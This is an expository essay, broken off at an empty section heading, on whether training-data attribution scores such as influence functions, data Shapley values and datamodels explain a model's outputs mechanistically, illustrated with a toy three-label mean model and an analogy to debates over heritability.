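# Whether training-data attribution scores license mechanistic explanations of model outputs

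## What attribution scores measure, and what they are measured against

Training-data attribution is a family of machine-learning methods that trace a trained model's behaviour back to the examples in its training set. Each method takes one behaviour, such as a predicted label or the probability a language model gives to a sentence, and assigns every training example a number, its attribution score, for how much it contributed. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled data, choose what to train on next and trace facts in generated text. Others have proposed using them to decide how to pay the people whose data a model uses. The underlying mathematics is older than deep learning and comes partly from robust statistics and partly from cooperative game theory.

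Researchers also use the scores as explanations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought one of the main techniques into deep learning and opened with the question "Why did the system make this prediction?" *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) still names explanation as the distinctive use of attribution. But someone who asks why a model gave a particular answer may want any of four things, and a score that provides one may not provide the others.

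### Four replies to one question

A very small model helps to distinguish them. Its training set contains only the labels 1, 2 and 9. Training finds the single number with the smallest average squared distance to the labels, which is their mean, 4. The trained model answers every query with that number.

Someone might reply with a *description of average contribution*: across many training sets, models trained with the 9 gave answers that were higher by some amount, on average, than models trained without it. This claim is about the population of models, so it can be true even if the model at hand is an exception.

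A *causal claim about training* concerns an intervention and its result, for example that this model would have answered 1.5 if the 9 had been missing. This is a single-case claim because it concerns one model and one answer, but causal claims can also be about averages.

A *developmental explanation* describes how training produced the answer. Suppose the learner processes its labels one at a time and stores a running mean. The mean goes from 1 to 1.5 to 4 if the labels come in the order 1, 2, 9, and from 9 to 5 to 4 if they come in the order 9, 1, 2. The finished models are identical but their histories differ, so a correct developmental explanation of one is false of the other.

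A *mechanistic explanation* describes how the finished model's parts produce the output. Here, the whole explanation is that the model stores the number 4 and returns it. The 9 is not part of this explanation. A learner whose training labels were 4, 4 and 4 would produce the same model with the same mechanism, although deleting any one of its labels would change nothing. For a large neural network, the explanation would involve many internal parts and their interactions, and philosophers have argued at length about what such an explanation has to contain.

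Koh and Liang made a version of this distinction. They wrote that earlier work explained predictions "in terms of the model", for instance by altering the test input and seeing how the prediction changed, whereas they wanted to explain where the model came from. Whether such an explanation also answers the question they opened with depends on what the scores compare.

### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

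Let $D$ be the training set, with $n$ examples, and let $v(S)$ be the output of interest after training on some subset $S$ of $D$. In the small model $v(S)$ is the mean of the labels in $S$. The leave-one-out effect of example $i$ is

$$v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}),$$

the output with everything in place minus the output after retraining without $i$. For the 9 it is $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$. For the 1 it is $-1.5$ and for the 2 it is $-1$, because the mean rises when either of them goes. (Koh and Liang subtract in the opposite order, and they usually track the loss on a test example rather than the output, so signs need care when one moves between papers.)

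An exact calculation takes one retraining per example, which is hopeless for a model with millions of training documents. The influence function is a way around this. Write $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ for the loss on example $z_i$, a measure of how badly the parameters $\theta$ fit it. Write $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell(z_j;\theta)$ for the average loss, and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise $R$. Now give example $i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and let $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ be the parameters that minimise $R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient vanishes:

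$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then set $\varepsilon = 0$. The first term contributes $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}$, where $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The second contributes $\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$. Hence

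$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

Each example carries weight $1/n$ in the average, so deleting one amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the output as a function of the parameters. The chain rule, with the sign arranged to match the definition above, then gives

$$v(D) - v(D\setminus\{i\}) \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

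The last factor is large for examples that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian expresses what Koh and Liang call the resistance of the other training points, which limits how far the parameters move in directions where the average loss curves steeply. $\nabla f$ converts the change in the parameters into a change in the output.

In the small model, the loss is $\ell = \frac12(y-\theta)^2$, where $y$ is the label. At $\theta = 4$, the loss gradient for the example labeled 9 is $-5$, the Hessian is 1, and $f(\theta)=\theta$ has gradient 1. The estimate is therefore $5/3$, while the true leave-one-out effect is 2.5.

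The gap between $5/3$ and 2.5 arises because the reweighted answer, $\hat\theta_\varepsilon = (4 + 9\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$, is a curve, and the influence function approximates it with a straight line. The line has the curve's slope at $\varepsilon = 0$, which is 5, and extends to $\varepsilon = -1/3$, where the 9 is deleted. This calculation keeps the Hessian at 1, even though deleting the 9 removes a third of the curvature. Dividing $5/3$ by the remaining $2/3$ gives 2.5. The gap is large because the deleted label is one of only three, and with a million labels the two numbers would hardly differ. Although $5/3$ is a poor estimate of 2.5, it is the exact answer to a slightly different question, which is how fast the output moves when the weight of the 9 changes a little, scaled to the weight of one example.

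The difference can be larger. Suppose we measure the model's squared error on a test case whose true value is 4. The error and its gradient are both zero, so the influence function gives every training example a score of zero, but deleting the 9 raises the loss from 0 to 3.125.

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex and that training has reached the minimum. Deep networks violate convexity, and engineers often stop training them early. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method for large models, which projects the gradients into fewer dimensions and replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to invert. They consider it unclear whether the resulting score still approximates the leave-one-out effect or some other quantity. So both the estimand, which is the exact quantity a method is meant to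 estimate, and the accuracy of the estimate are uncertain. Researchers check accuracy by retraining, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reduces the compute needed for one such check by correcting for training noise.

### The data Shapley value and the datamodel

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, started from a problem of payment. A thousand patients hand over their medical histories, a hospital trains a classifier for heart disease on them, and each patient is owed a share. How large a share? Game theorists had an answer for players who earn a joint reward, the Shapley value, and Ghorbani and Zou treated each training example as a player. The data Shapley value of example $i$ is

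$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The sum runs over every subset $S$ of the other examples, $|S|$ is the number of examples in $S$, and the binomial coefficient $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ counts the subsets of that size. In their paper, $v$ is a performance score such as accuracy on held-out cases, but the formula also applies to a single output.

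Equivalently, one can add the examples to an empty training set one at a time, retrain after each addition, and record how much the output changes when $i$ is added. Averaging that change over all possible orders gives the same result. These orders describe how the dataset could grow, not how a single training run reads its data.

The labels 1, 2 and 9 can be added in six orders. In two of them, the 9 comes last and raises the mean from 1.5 to 4, a gain of 2.5. In one, it follows only the 1, for a gain of 4, and in another it follows only the 2, for a gain of 3.5. In the remaining two, it comes first, and its gain depends on what the model predicts before training. If an empty dataset is assigned a value of 0, the gain is 9 and the average over the six orders is $30.5/6$, about 5.08. If the untrained model predicts 4, the gain is 5 and the average is 3.75.

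Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took a statistical route. They chose a distribution over subsets of the training set, trained a model on each subset they drew, and recorded each model's output on one fixed input. Then they fitted a regression that predicts the output from nothing except which examples were present:

$$g(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathbf{1}(i\in S).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(i\in S)$ equals 1 if example $i$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise, $w_0$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of example $i$. The fit minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty drives many weights to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on only part of the training set. In each experiment, every subset holds the same fraction $\alpha$ of the data. The experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection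 of small photographs with 50,000 training images, used 300,000 networks trained at $\alpha = 1/2$ and more at other fractions.

If the subsets are all the pairs of the three labels, then $\alpha = 2/3$, and the outputs are 1.5 for the 1 and 2, 5 for the 1 and 9, and 5.5 for the 2 and 9. With no penalty and $w_0 = 0$, the weights 0.5, 1 and 4.5 reproduce all three outputs exactly. If the subsets are single labels, then $\alpha = 1/3$ and the weights are 1, 2 and 9, so the score of the 9 doubles when the subsets shrink from two labels to one.

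Because all the subsets have the same size, the regression can offset a change in the constant by shifting every weight equally. With $w_0 = 4$, weights of $-1.5$, $-1$ and 2.5 fit the pairs just as perfectly, and these are the leave-one-out effects again. Only the gaps between weights are unaffected by the choice of constant, and they still depend on subset size. The weight on the 9 exceeds the weight on the 1 by 4 for pairs and by 8 for single labels. The constant also affects predictions for subsets of other sizes. For the full training set, the fit with $w_0 = 0$ predicts 6, while the fit with $w_0 = 4$ predicts the correct value of 4.

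### Where the reference comes in

The 9 now has scores of 2.5, 5/3, 5.08, 3.75, 4.5 and 9, all for a model that answers 4. All six are correctly calculated, and each compares training on the actual data with some alternative. The model doesn't store these alternatives, so an analyst supplies them, usually by choosing a method and accepting its defaults. A score's reference distribution is the set of alternative datasets or training runs, together with their probabilities.

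The leave-one-out effect and the influence function measure an example's effect with the rest of the realised dataset held fixed. If the same 9 appears with an 8 and a 10, the mean is 9 with or without it, so both scores fall to zero. Ghorbani and Zou welcome a similar dependence in their own score. They write that a training example has no universal value, because its worth varies with the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data. For example, a patient's record might be worth more for training a logistic regression than a neural network. The realised dataset is a natural reference for questions about a particular model, since that model was trained on it.

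**Subset weights.** Deng and colleagues write several scores as weighted sums of marginal contributions $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$, where the weight of a subset $S$ depends only on its size. They generate the weights by letting every other example enter the training set independently with probability $t$. Setting $t=1$ gives the leave-one-out effect, and $t=1/2$ gives the data Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all subsets equally. Drawing $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value itself. For the 9, with an empty dataset worth 0, the weights are as follows.

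| | No other label present | One other label | Both other labels | Score of the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from adding the 9 | 9 | 3.75 | 2.5 | |
| Weight in the leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Weight in the data Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4.75 |
| Weight in the data Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5.08 |

The marginal contributions are the same in every row. Adding a label of 9 changes the result a lot when the dataset is small and less when it is larger. The scores differ because they weight these contributions differently.

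Ghorbani and Zou justify their choice of weights by fairness. An example that never changes anything should score zero, two examples that always contribute equally should get the same score, and scores should add up across performance measures. Deng and colleagues place the leave-one-out effect in a wider family of scores that satisfy all these conditions, so the conditions are not quite enough to single out the Shapley value, although Ghorbani and Zou say they are. Singling it out takes one more condition, called efficiency in game theory, which requires the scores to sum to the whole value of the dataset. The case for the Banzhaf value is that its ranking of examples best survives noise in training. Beta Shapley, another variant, can favour small subsets on the ground that contributions to large ones are often too small to tell apart. These are sensible reasons for choosing weights to pay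 contributors or clean a dataset, but they don't bear on why one model answered as it did.

The datamodel's fraction $\alpha$ is also free to vary, and Ilyas and colleagues illustrate its effect with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, nearly every subset still contains plenty of other planes on blue skies, so the output barely varies and no single training image gets much weight, even if the images matter a great deal together. With a smaller $\alpha$, subsets leave out whole groups of these images, and each group's joint effect is divided among its members. An unusual photograph that the model classifies correctly because of two or three training images needs a larger $\alpha$, since a small one spreads their effect across all the other images left out with them. Ilyas and colleagues found that the most useful fraction varies with the task, and they estimated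 datamodels at several fractions.

**The source of the other examples.** All the subsets so far come from one fixed dataset. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls this a fundamental limitation of data Shapley, because a dataset is itself a random draw, and instead averages the Shapley value over datasets drawn from the underlying population. Suppose the labels 1 and 2 were a low draw from a population with a mean of 6. Adding a 9 to one random label then raises the mean by 1.5 on average, and adding it to two raises it by 1. With an empty dataset worth 0, the distributional value of the 9 in a dataset of three is $(9 + 1.5 + 1)/3$, or about 3.83, compared with an ordinary Shapley value of 5.08. The distributional value is more useful to a buyer who has not yet collected the rest of the data. It is less closely tied to the model that answers 4,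 because that model's other labels were 1 and 2.

Unlike the averaging model, neural networks start from random weights and read their data in random batches, so two training runs on the same dataset can yield models that disagree about a given input. Ilyas and colleagues therefore define the output as a random variable, and they state that datamodels are for studying a class of models rather than a specific one. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework on this randomness. In that framework, a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models, each training run is a single draw from it, and an example's influence is the change that removing it makes to the distribution.

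An average effect can hide differences between individual runs. If the learner in the example instead picks two of its three labels at random and returns their mean, it answers 1.5, 5 or 5.5 with equal probability, for an average of 4. Without the 9, it always answers 1.5. The average effect of the 9 is still 2.5, but the effect on an individual run is 3.5 or 4 if the learner picked the 9, and 0 if it didn't. Removing the 9 also eliminates the variation between runs, which a difference of averages doesn't measure.

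Mlodozeniec and colleagues distinguish mean influence, the shift in the average output when a training example is removed, from measures such as Wasserstein influence, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn the original distribution of outputs into the new one. In a one-dimensional regression task, they found that the most influential training point differed between the two measures. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average only modestly but made the outputs after retraining far more uncertain. Deng and colleagues instead describe a trajectory-specific leave-one-out method, which holds the batches and starting weights of one actual run fixed and follows the effect of removing an example through the later steps.

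**The value of an untrained model.** A score that gives weight to the empty subset requires a value for a model that has learned nothing. Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm begins every pass by looking up this value. In general, Shapley values sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, where $\emptyset$ is the empty dataset. Deng and colleagues write the efficiency condition with a sum of $v(D)$, which is correct only if $v(\emptyset) = 0$. If $v(\emptyset) = 0$, the Shapley values of the 1, the 2 and the 9 are about $-0.92$, $-0.17$ and 5.08, and their sum is 4. If $v(\emptyset) = 4$, they are $-2.25$, $-1.5$ and 3.75, and their sum is 0.

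The starting value shifts every example's score by the same amount, $v(\emptyset)/n$, so it can change the signs of the scores but not their ranking. If the untrained model guesses $-1$, the score of the example labelled 2 becomes positive, about 0.17, so a label that lowered the answer now counts as having raised it. In practice the starting value is seldom an obvious zero. A classifier with ten equally common classes gets about a tenth of its cases right before any training. When someone attributes a behaviour to fine-tuning data alone, the "empty" model is the pretrained one, with everything it had already learned.

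## The view that scores describe contributions across a population

Every attribution score depends on a reference distribution, so one might conclude that the score describes only that distribution. On this view, saying that the label 9 contributed 5.08 is like stating the average height of the men in a town. The average may be correct, but it doesn't give any particular man's height, let alone explain how he reached it.

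The simplest argument for the view is that the scores are calculated without using the parameters of the model being explained. To compute a data Shapley value or a datamodel weight, an analyst needs only a learning algorithm, the training examples, a distribution over subsets and an output to measure. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) criticise Shapley methods that retrain on subsets because they give the same score for every model the algorithm might produce, and so can't target the model from one particular run. For example, two runs on the same photographs might produce one network that recognises planes by their wings and another that relies on blue sky. Each training photograph would have the same Shapley value for both networks, so the values can't show which mechanism either network uses.

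This argument does not apply to every method. An influence function uses gradients and a Hessian computed at the parameters of one trained model, so two runs can give different scores, and Wang and colleagues propose a version of the Shapley value for a single run. A defender of the population view can answer that an influence function still compares the model with those that slightly different weights on the data would have produced. On this view, it describes a small family of models and does not examine the inside of any of them.

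### Explanations as statistics of functions

A statistic takes something complicated, such as a dataset, and returns something simple, such as a mean. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanation algorithms do the same to functions. They mainly mean post-hoc methods, which analyse a model after training, often by crediting parts of its input. They define a statistic of a function as any rule $F(f, P, x)$ that takes a function $f$, a probability distribution $P$ over its inputs and one particular input $x$, and returns a short list of numbers. SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among input features, fits this definition. The derivative of $f$, its error rate on new data and most measures of fairness fit it too. Calling a statistic an explanation therefore adds nothing to the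 mathematics, and showing that it explains anything requires a separate argument.

Bordt and colleagues call the missing ingredient an interpretation. A statistic has one if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Nobody can prove this outright, but one can argue for it by showing that several independent attempts to formalise the concept are equivalent, as happened when Turing, Church and others defined computability. One can also list the properties that any formalisation must have and prove that only one candidate has them. Feature attribution methods don't converge in this way. They are all meant to identify which features are important for a prediction, but they give very different answers, so they can't all be formalising the same concept.

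Bordt and colleagues also warn that people misread even simple statistics that do have an interpretation. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Reading it correctly means imagining repeated experiments, even when only one took place. Many readers mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. On the population view, attribution scores are tempting to misread in a similar way, as describing the single model being studied rather than many imagined retrainings.

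Bordt and colleagues don't discuss training examples, but their account extends to them if we replace the input with a training set, written as a list of $n$ zeros and ones that records which examples are present. The function to summarise is then $v$, which maps each list to the output after training, and the reference distribution replaces the distribution over inputs. Leave-one-out effects, data Shapley values and datamodel weights are all statistics of $v$.

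The argument is in one respect stronger for training examples than for input features. With input features, $f$ is the trained model, so the statistic at least summarises the thing that needs explaining. The statistic for training examples instead summarises how a learning algorithm responds to data, and the trained model enters only as the single value $v(D)$. Scores also diverge for training examples, as they do for input features. The label 9 had six different scores, all correct, so they can't all be answers to "how important was the 9?"

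However, this classification is not enough to establish the population view. A counterfactual explanation, which finds the nearest input that would have received a different label, is also a statistic of a function, yet it concerns a single input. Bordt and colleagues cite it as a statistic with a clear interpretation. Similarly, for a learner without randomness, the leave-one-out effect is the difference that one training example made to one output. Bordt and colleagues also extend their framework to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings, because its tools compute statistics of the network's activations. If they are right, being a statistic does not disqualify a score as a mechanistic explanation.

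The position paper does establish that anyone who offers a score as the answer to a question has to show that the score formalises that question. Good benchmark results are not a substitute. As Bordt and colleagues point out, it would be absurd to settle the meaning of the mean and the median by comparing their performance on a collection of representative distributions.

### A score for examples the model never saw

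The distributional Shapley value, which averages over datasets drawn from a population, builds that population into the score. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, devised it so that buyers and sellers of data could agree on a price. With the ordinary Shapley value, a seller works out what an example is worth within the seller's own dataset and charges accordingly, but the buyer holds different data, and nothing guarantees that the example is worth the same there. Let $\phi(z;B)$ be the ordinary data Shapley value of example $z$ in dataset $B$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the population from which data come. The distributional Shapley value for datasets of size $m$ is

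$$\nu(z) = \mathbb{E}_{B\sim\mathcal{D}^{m-1}}\big[\phi(z;\,B\cup\{z\})\big].$$

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that this equals

$$\nu(z) = \mathbb{E}_{k,\,S}\big[v(S\cup\{z\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $k$ is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to $m$ and $S$ consists of $k-1$ fresh draws from $\mathcal{D}$. The reason is that the Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. When the companions are independent draws from one population, all subsets of a given size are statistically alike, so there is no need to draw a whole dataset and then work through its subsets. This also yields an algorithm: pick a size at random, draw that many companions, train with and without $z$, record the difference and repeat.

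The second formula contains no actual training set, and $z$ doesn't have to belong to one. Ghorbani and colleagues show that similar examples have similar values if the learner responds smoothly to changes in its data, and they use this to estimate the values of untested examples by interpolation. An example that played no part in training a particular model therefore has the same kind of score as one that did. This is the clearest case for the population view, because the score of an unused example can't describe how that model was produced.

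The score reflects the example's place in the population. Ghorbani and colleagues consider the task of estimating a population mean $\mu$, where performance improves as the estimate gets closer to $\mu$. An example is worth more than average when its squared distance from $\mu$ is smaller than that of a typical draw. A 9 would therefore be worth more in a population centred on 8 than in an equally spread population centred on 6, regardless of who owned it.

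How much can the value shift when the population does? Suppose that replacing one example in a training set of size $k$ changes the performance by at most $\beta(k)$ per unit of distance between the old example and the new. Then, for a fixed performance measure and two populations $\mathcal{D}_s$ and $\mathcal{D}_t$,

$$|\nu_s(z)-\nu_t(z)| \le C_m W, \qquad C_m = \frac{2}{m}\big(\beta(1) + 2\beta(2) + \dots + (m-1)\beta(m-1)\big),$$

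where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two populations. This sounds reassuring, but the guarantee is weak for single examples. For the kernel method that Ghorbani and colleagues analyse, $\beta(k)$ has the form $c/k$, and $C_m$ comes to $2c(m-1)/m$, or nearly $2c$ however large the dataset. Individual values typically shrink in proportion to $1/m$. In a large dataset, then, the bound says little about any one example unless the two populations almost coincide.

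Their data-market experiment compares an example's value averaged over possible companion examples with its value in a particular dataset. Each buyer held 100 or 500 examples, and a broker offered the same number. The broker computed distributional values without seeing the buyer's data, and the buyer then computed ordinary Shapley values on the two sets combined. Across four data sources the two rankings generally agreed well, though the rank correlation sometimes fell to about 0.6. Even then, the parties agreed on the worth of the bundle as a whole, which is enough for a sale. But a correlation of 0.6 is low enough that the average could mislead someone who wants to know which examples mattered in one particular dataset.

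### Heritability and the causes of a trait

Geneticists argued about this kind of inference long before machine learning researchers did. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that such shares don't measure what genes cause. Applying his argument to attribution scores relies on an analogy, but a close one.

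He began with a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be absurd. Dividing a man's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment makes no more sense. Scientists therefore changed the question and asked how far individuals deviate from the population mean, and what the deviations go with:

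$$Y - \mu = (G-\mu) + (E-\mu) + GE + e.$$

Here $Y$ is one individual's trait, $\mu$ is the population mean, $G$ is the average among everyone with the same genotype, and $E$ is the average among everyone in the same environment. The interaction term $GE$ is the deviation shared by people with the same genotype and environment, minus the separate deviations for genotype and environment, and $e$ is the remainder.

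The problem is that $G$ averages over whichever environments happen to be common, and $E$ over whichever genotypes happen to be common, so both terms can change with the mix even though no gene acts any differently. Lewontin calls this a local analysis. He thinks the proper object of study is the norm of reaction, a table or curve that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. He replotted old data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, with one curve per genotype. Many of the curves cross, which means that one genotype does better than another at some temperatures and worse at others.

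Mistaking the shares of variance for the curves leads to several errors. A trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely in a new environment. Genetic variance can be small because a gene has little effect, or because everyone in the population carries the same version of a gene that has a large effect. Putting everyone in the same environment removes one source of variation, but it can increase the total variance if the genotypes differ most in that environment.

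The example most relevant to mechanism concerns income. A gene that affects pigment might change skin colour, which might lead to discrimination in hiring and so to low earnings. An analysis of variance would count this as heritability of economic success. The statistic would be correct, but anyone who looked for the mechanism inside the body would miss the discrimination by employers.

In the same argument applied to training data, the presence or absence of a training example corresponds to the genotype, and the other examples and the random choices in training correspond to the environment. The output is the trait, and $v$, tabulated over every possible training set, is the norm of reaction. A datamodel weight is then a main effect under one mix of environments. We can't tell from a high score how an example affects an output, just as we can't tell from heritability how a gene affects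 a salary.

Lewontin allowed one exception, for cases where genes and environment simply add. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so the mix doesn't matter and the analysis of variance does recover the functional relationship. He distrusted the usual reasons for assuming additivity, including the idea that a sum is a good first approximation, because a first-order expansion is reliable only near the point of expansion. An influence function is such an expansion, taken around the actual training set. With training data, though, researchers can check additivity instead of assuming it. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, characterise the fitted datamodel exactly in terms of Fourier coefficients, which separate the effects of single examples from those of combinations. The paper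 also gives a way to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting it.

The analogy is weaker in other respects too. An engineer with enough computing power can retrain the same learner on any subset of the data, but nobody can raise the same person in a hundred environments. The engineer can also select training examples at random, whereas genes can influence which environments their carriers encounter. Heritability is a share of variance, so it is never negative, while most attribution scores are signed differences. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, also criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring the effect of a genotype or location with the measurable factors behind it. The same confusion can arise with training data, because learning that a document mattered doesn't show what in the document mattered.

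Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, come nearest to applying heritability to attribution. They adapt it to measure how far explanatory variables account for an outcome, including a model's output, but their variables are not training examples. Some who accept Lewontin's argument still think comparisons across a population are meaningful. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that dividing credit for a single case between genes and environment makes no sense, but that one may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population. He objects that other researchers measure causal strength with an unsuitable tool, an argument he develops in another article.

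### An effect that changes sign

An average can hide interactions between training documents. For example, two documents, A and B, might give different answers to the same question. A model trained on only one of them answers confidently, a model trained on both hedges, and a model trained on neither gives no answer. Let the output be 1 for a confident answer and 0 otherwise.

| | B absent | B present |
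|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0 | 1 |
| A present | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of adding A | +1 | −1 |

If B is present with probability $p$, whether or not A is, the average effect of A is

$$(1-p)(+1) + p(-1) = 1-2p.$$

At $p = 0.2$ this is $+0.6$, and at $p = 0.8$ it is $-0.6$. Only the frequency of B differs between the two populations. The learning algorithm, the documents and the response to every possible training set are the same. Raising a datamodel's subset fraction from 0.2 to 0.8 makes almost exactly this change in a large dataset, and the weight on A changes sign. The leave-one-out effect with both documents in place is $-1$, and the Shapley value, which averages over the two orders of adding them, is 0.

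Adding A raises or lowers the output by 1, depending on B, so no individual model shows an effect of 0.6. Someone who knows only the average of $+0.6$ can infer that A would make 80 per cent of these models confident, but not whether a particular model is one of them. The score of zero is even more misleading. Bordt and colleagues list, among common misreadings of feature attribution, the belief that a score of zero makes a feature irrelevant to the prediction. In this example, A has a Shapley value of zero even though it decides the output every time.

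Established methods for breaking a function into parts have the same problem when analysts use them to compare populations. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, keep the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ fixed and vary the population. Accumulated local effects, one such method, gives $x_1$ a main effect whose slope is the average value of $x_2$. The slope is therefore zero in a population where $x_2$ averages zero and $\mu$ in one where it averages $\mu$. An analyst comparing the two can conclude that the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed, when only the distribution of the inputs has changed.

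Quintero and colleagues show that a decomposition avoids this error if it doesn't depend on the input distribution, and they conjecture that every reasonable additive decomposition that does depend on it is at risk. Similarly, if a training example scores higher in one corpus than in another, it doesn't follow that the learner treats the example differently.

### The reply that an average effect is still an effect

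The $+0.6$ can still be a causal effect. If A is included in training sets at random, the difference between the two average outputs is the average effect of adding A in a population where a fifth of the training sets contain B. Similarly, a drug that helps most patients and harms a few has an average causal effect, even though that effect would differ in another population of patients.

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, goes further and treats all explanation of model predictions as causal inquiry. He borrows three conditions from the philosopher James Woodward: a causal explanation must be at least approximately accurate, yield the actual outcome when the cause takes its actual value, and correctly describe how the outcome would differ under some intervention on the cause. Watson applies these conditions to input features, but they apply equally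 well to the presence of a training document. The full table for A and B then satisfies all three, but the figure of $+0.6$ alone doesn't, because it yields no outcome for any particular model. Watson also asks whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data. Training data add a third candidate, the learning algorithm, and a score can be faithful to how the algorithm behaves on average while misdescribing the particular model it produced.

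Variance components raise a harder problem than average effects, since they don't compare outcomes directly. Gao and Zhao begin with two variables that are each $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability and an outcome equal to their product. Apart from the labels, this is A and B at $p = 0.5$ when A also goes in half the time. Neither variable alone has any statistical association with the outcome, although changing either one always changes the outcome. To capture this, Gao and Zhao imagine giving a person with genes $G$ and environment $E$ a twin who has the same environment and a fresh, independent draw of genes $G'$, and they measure how far the two differ:

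$$\xi = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(Y(G,E) - Y(G',E)\big)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(Y(G,E)\big)}.$$

For A the result is 1, the highest possible value, even though its average effect is 0. The formula assumes that the two factors are causally independent, meaning that they are statistically independent and neither affects the other. When the variables affect one another, Gao and Zhao need a causal graph that shows how. They also assume comonotonicity, which means roughly that whatever hidden factors make an outcome high under one intervention also make it high under the others. They need an assumption of this kind because ordinary data never include the same person's outcomes under two different interventions. Engineers can often do without it because they can run training twice from the same starting weights, with and without A, and observe both outcomes.

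Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, give conditions for reading ordinary variance components causally. They order the explanatory variables and credit each one with the variance it explains beyond those before it. A component has a causal reading if the order never places an effect before its cause and if adjusting for the earlier variables removes all confounding between its variable and the outcome. Analysts must judge the confounding against the full causal graph, including variables they didn't measure. If there are no unmeasured common causes, every component has a causal reading.

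Randomly chosen training examples easily meet these conditions. Suppose A is included with probability 1/2 and B with probability 1/5, independently. The variance of the output is 0.25. With A first in the order, A explains 0.09 of the variance (36 per cent) and B explains the remaining 0.16 (64 per cent). With B first, B explains none of it and A explains all of it. Both orders respect the causal graph, since neither document's presence affects the other's, and all four components have a causal interpretation. The shares stay the same if B is included with probability 4/5, even though the average effect of A changes sign.

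A causal reading of the components therefore doesn't determine how much of the variation is due to A. One could average over the possible orders, as Shapley methods do. Saarela and Karvanen prefer to treat parallel causes with a common role as a single unit. Here, their approach credits all of the variance to A and B jointly, without dividing it between them.

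## The view that scores estimate causal effects of training data

On the causal view, an attribution score estimates how a model's output would have differed if a training example had been absent. Training takes in a dataset, a learning algorithm and some random numbers, and returns a model. Engineers can change any of these inputs and train again, so they could remove the example and see how the output changes. The effect of removing it is therefore well defined, even when retraining would take too much compute to measure it.

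Philosophers call the underlying theory interventionism. In James Woodward's version, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and most of the theory concerns what counts as an intervention. Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* quotes Woodward's four conditions and checks them against machine learning. Suppose a coin toss decides whether document A goes into the training set. To count as an intervention, the toss must affect whether A is present and override anything else that would have decided this, such as a quality filter. It may affect the output only through A's presence, and it must be statistically independent of the output's other causes.

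The last two conditions are easy to break. If a publisher withdraws A together with fifty similar documents, a change in the output may be due to the other fifty. An engineer can avoid this problem by deciding separately whether to include each document. If deleting A moves every later document into a different training batch, the new order may also change the output. The engineer can avoid this by leaving the other documents in their original places or averaging over many orders.

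### Random inclusion as an experiment

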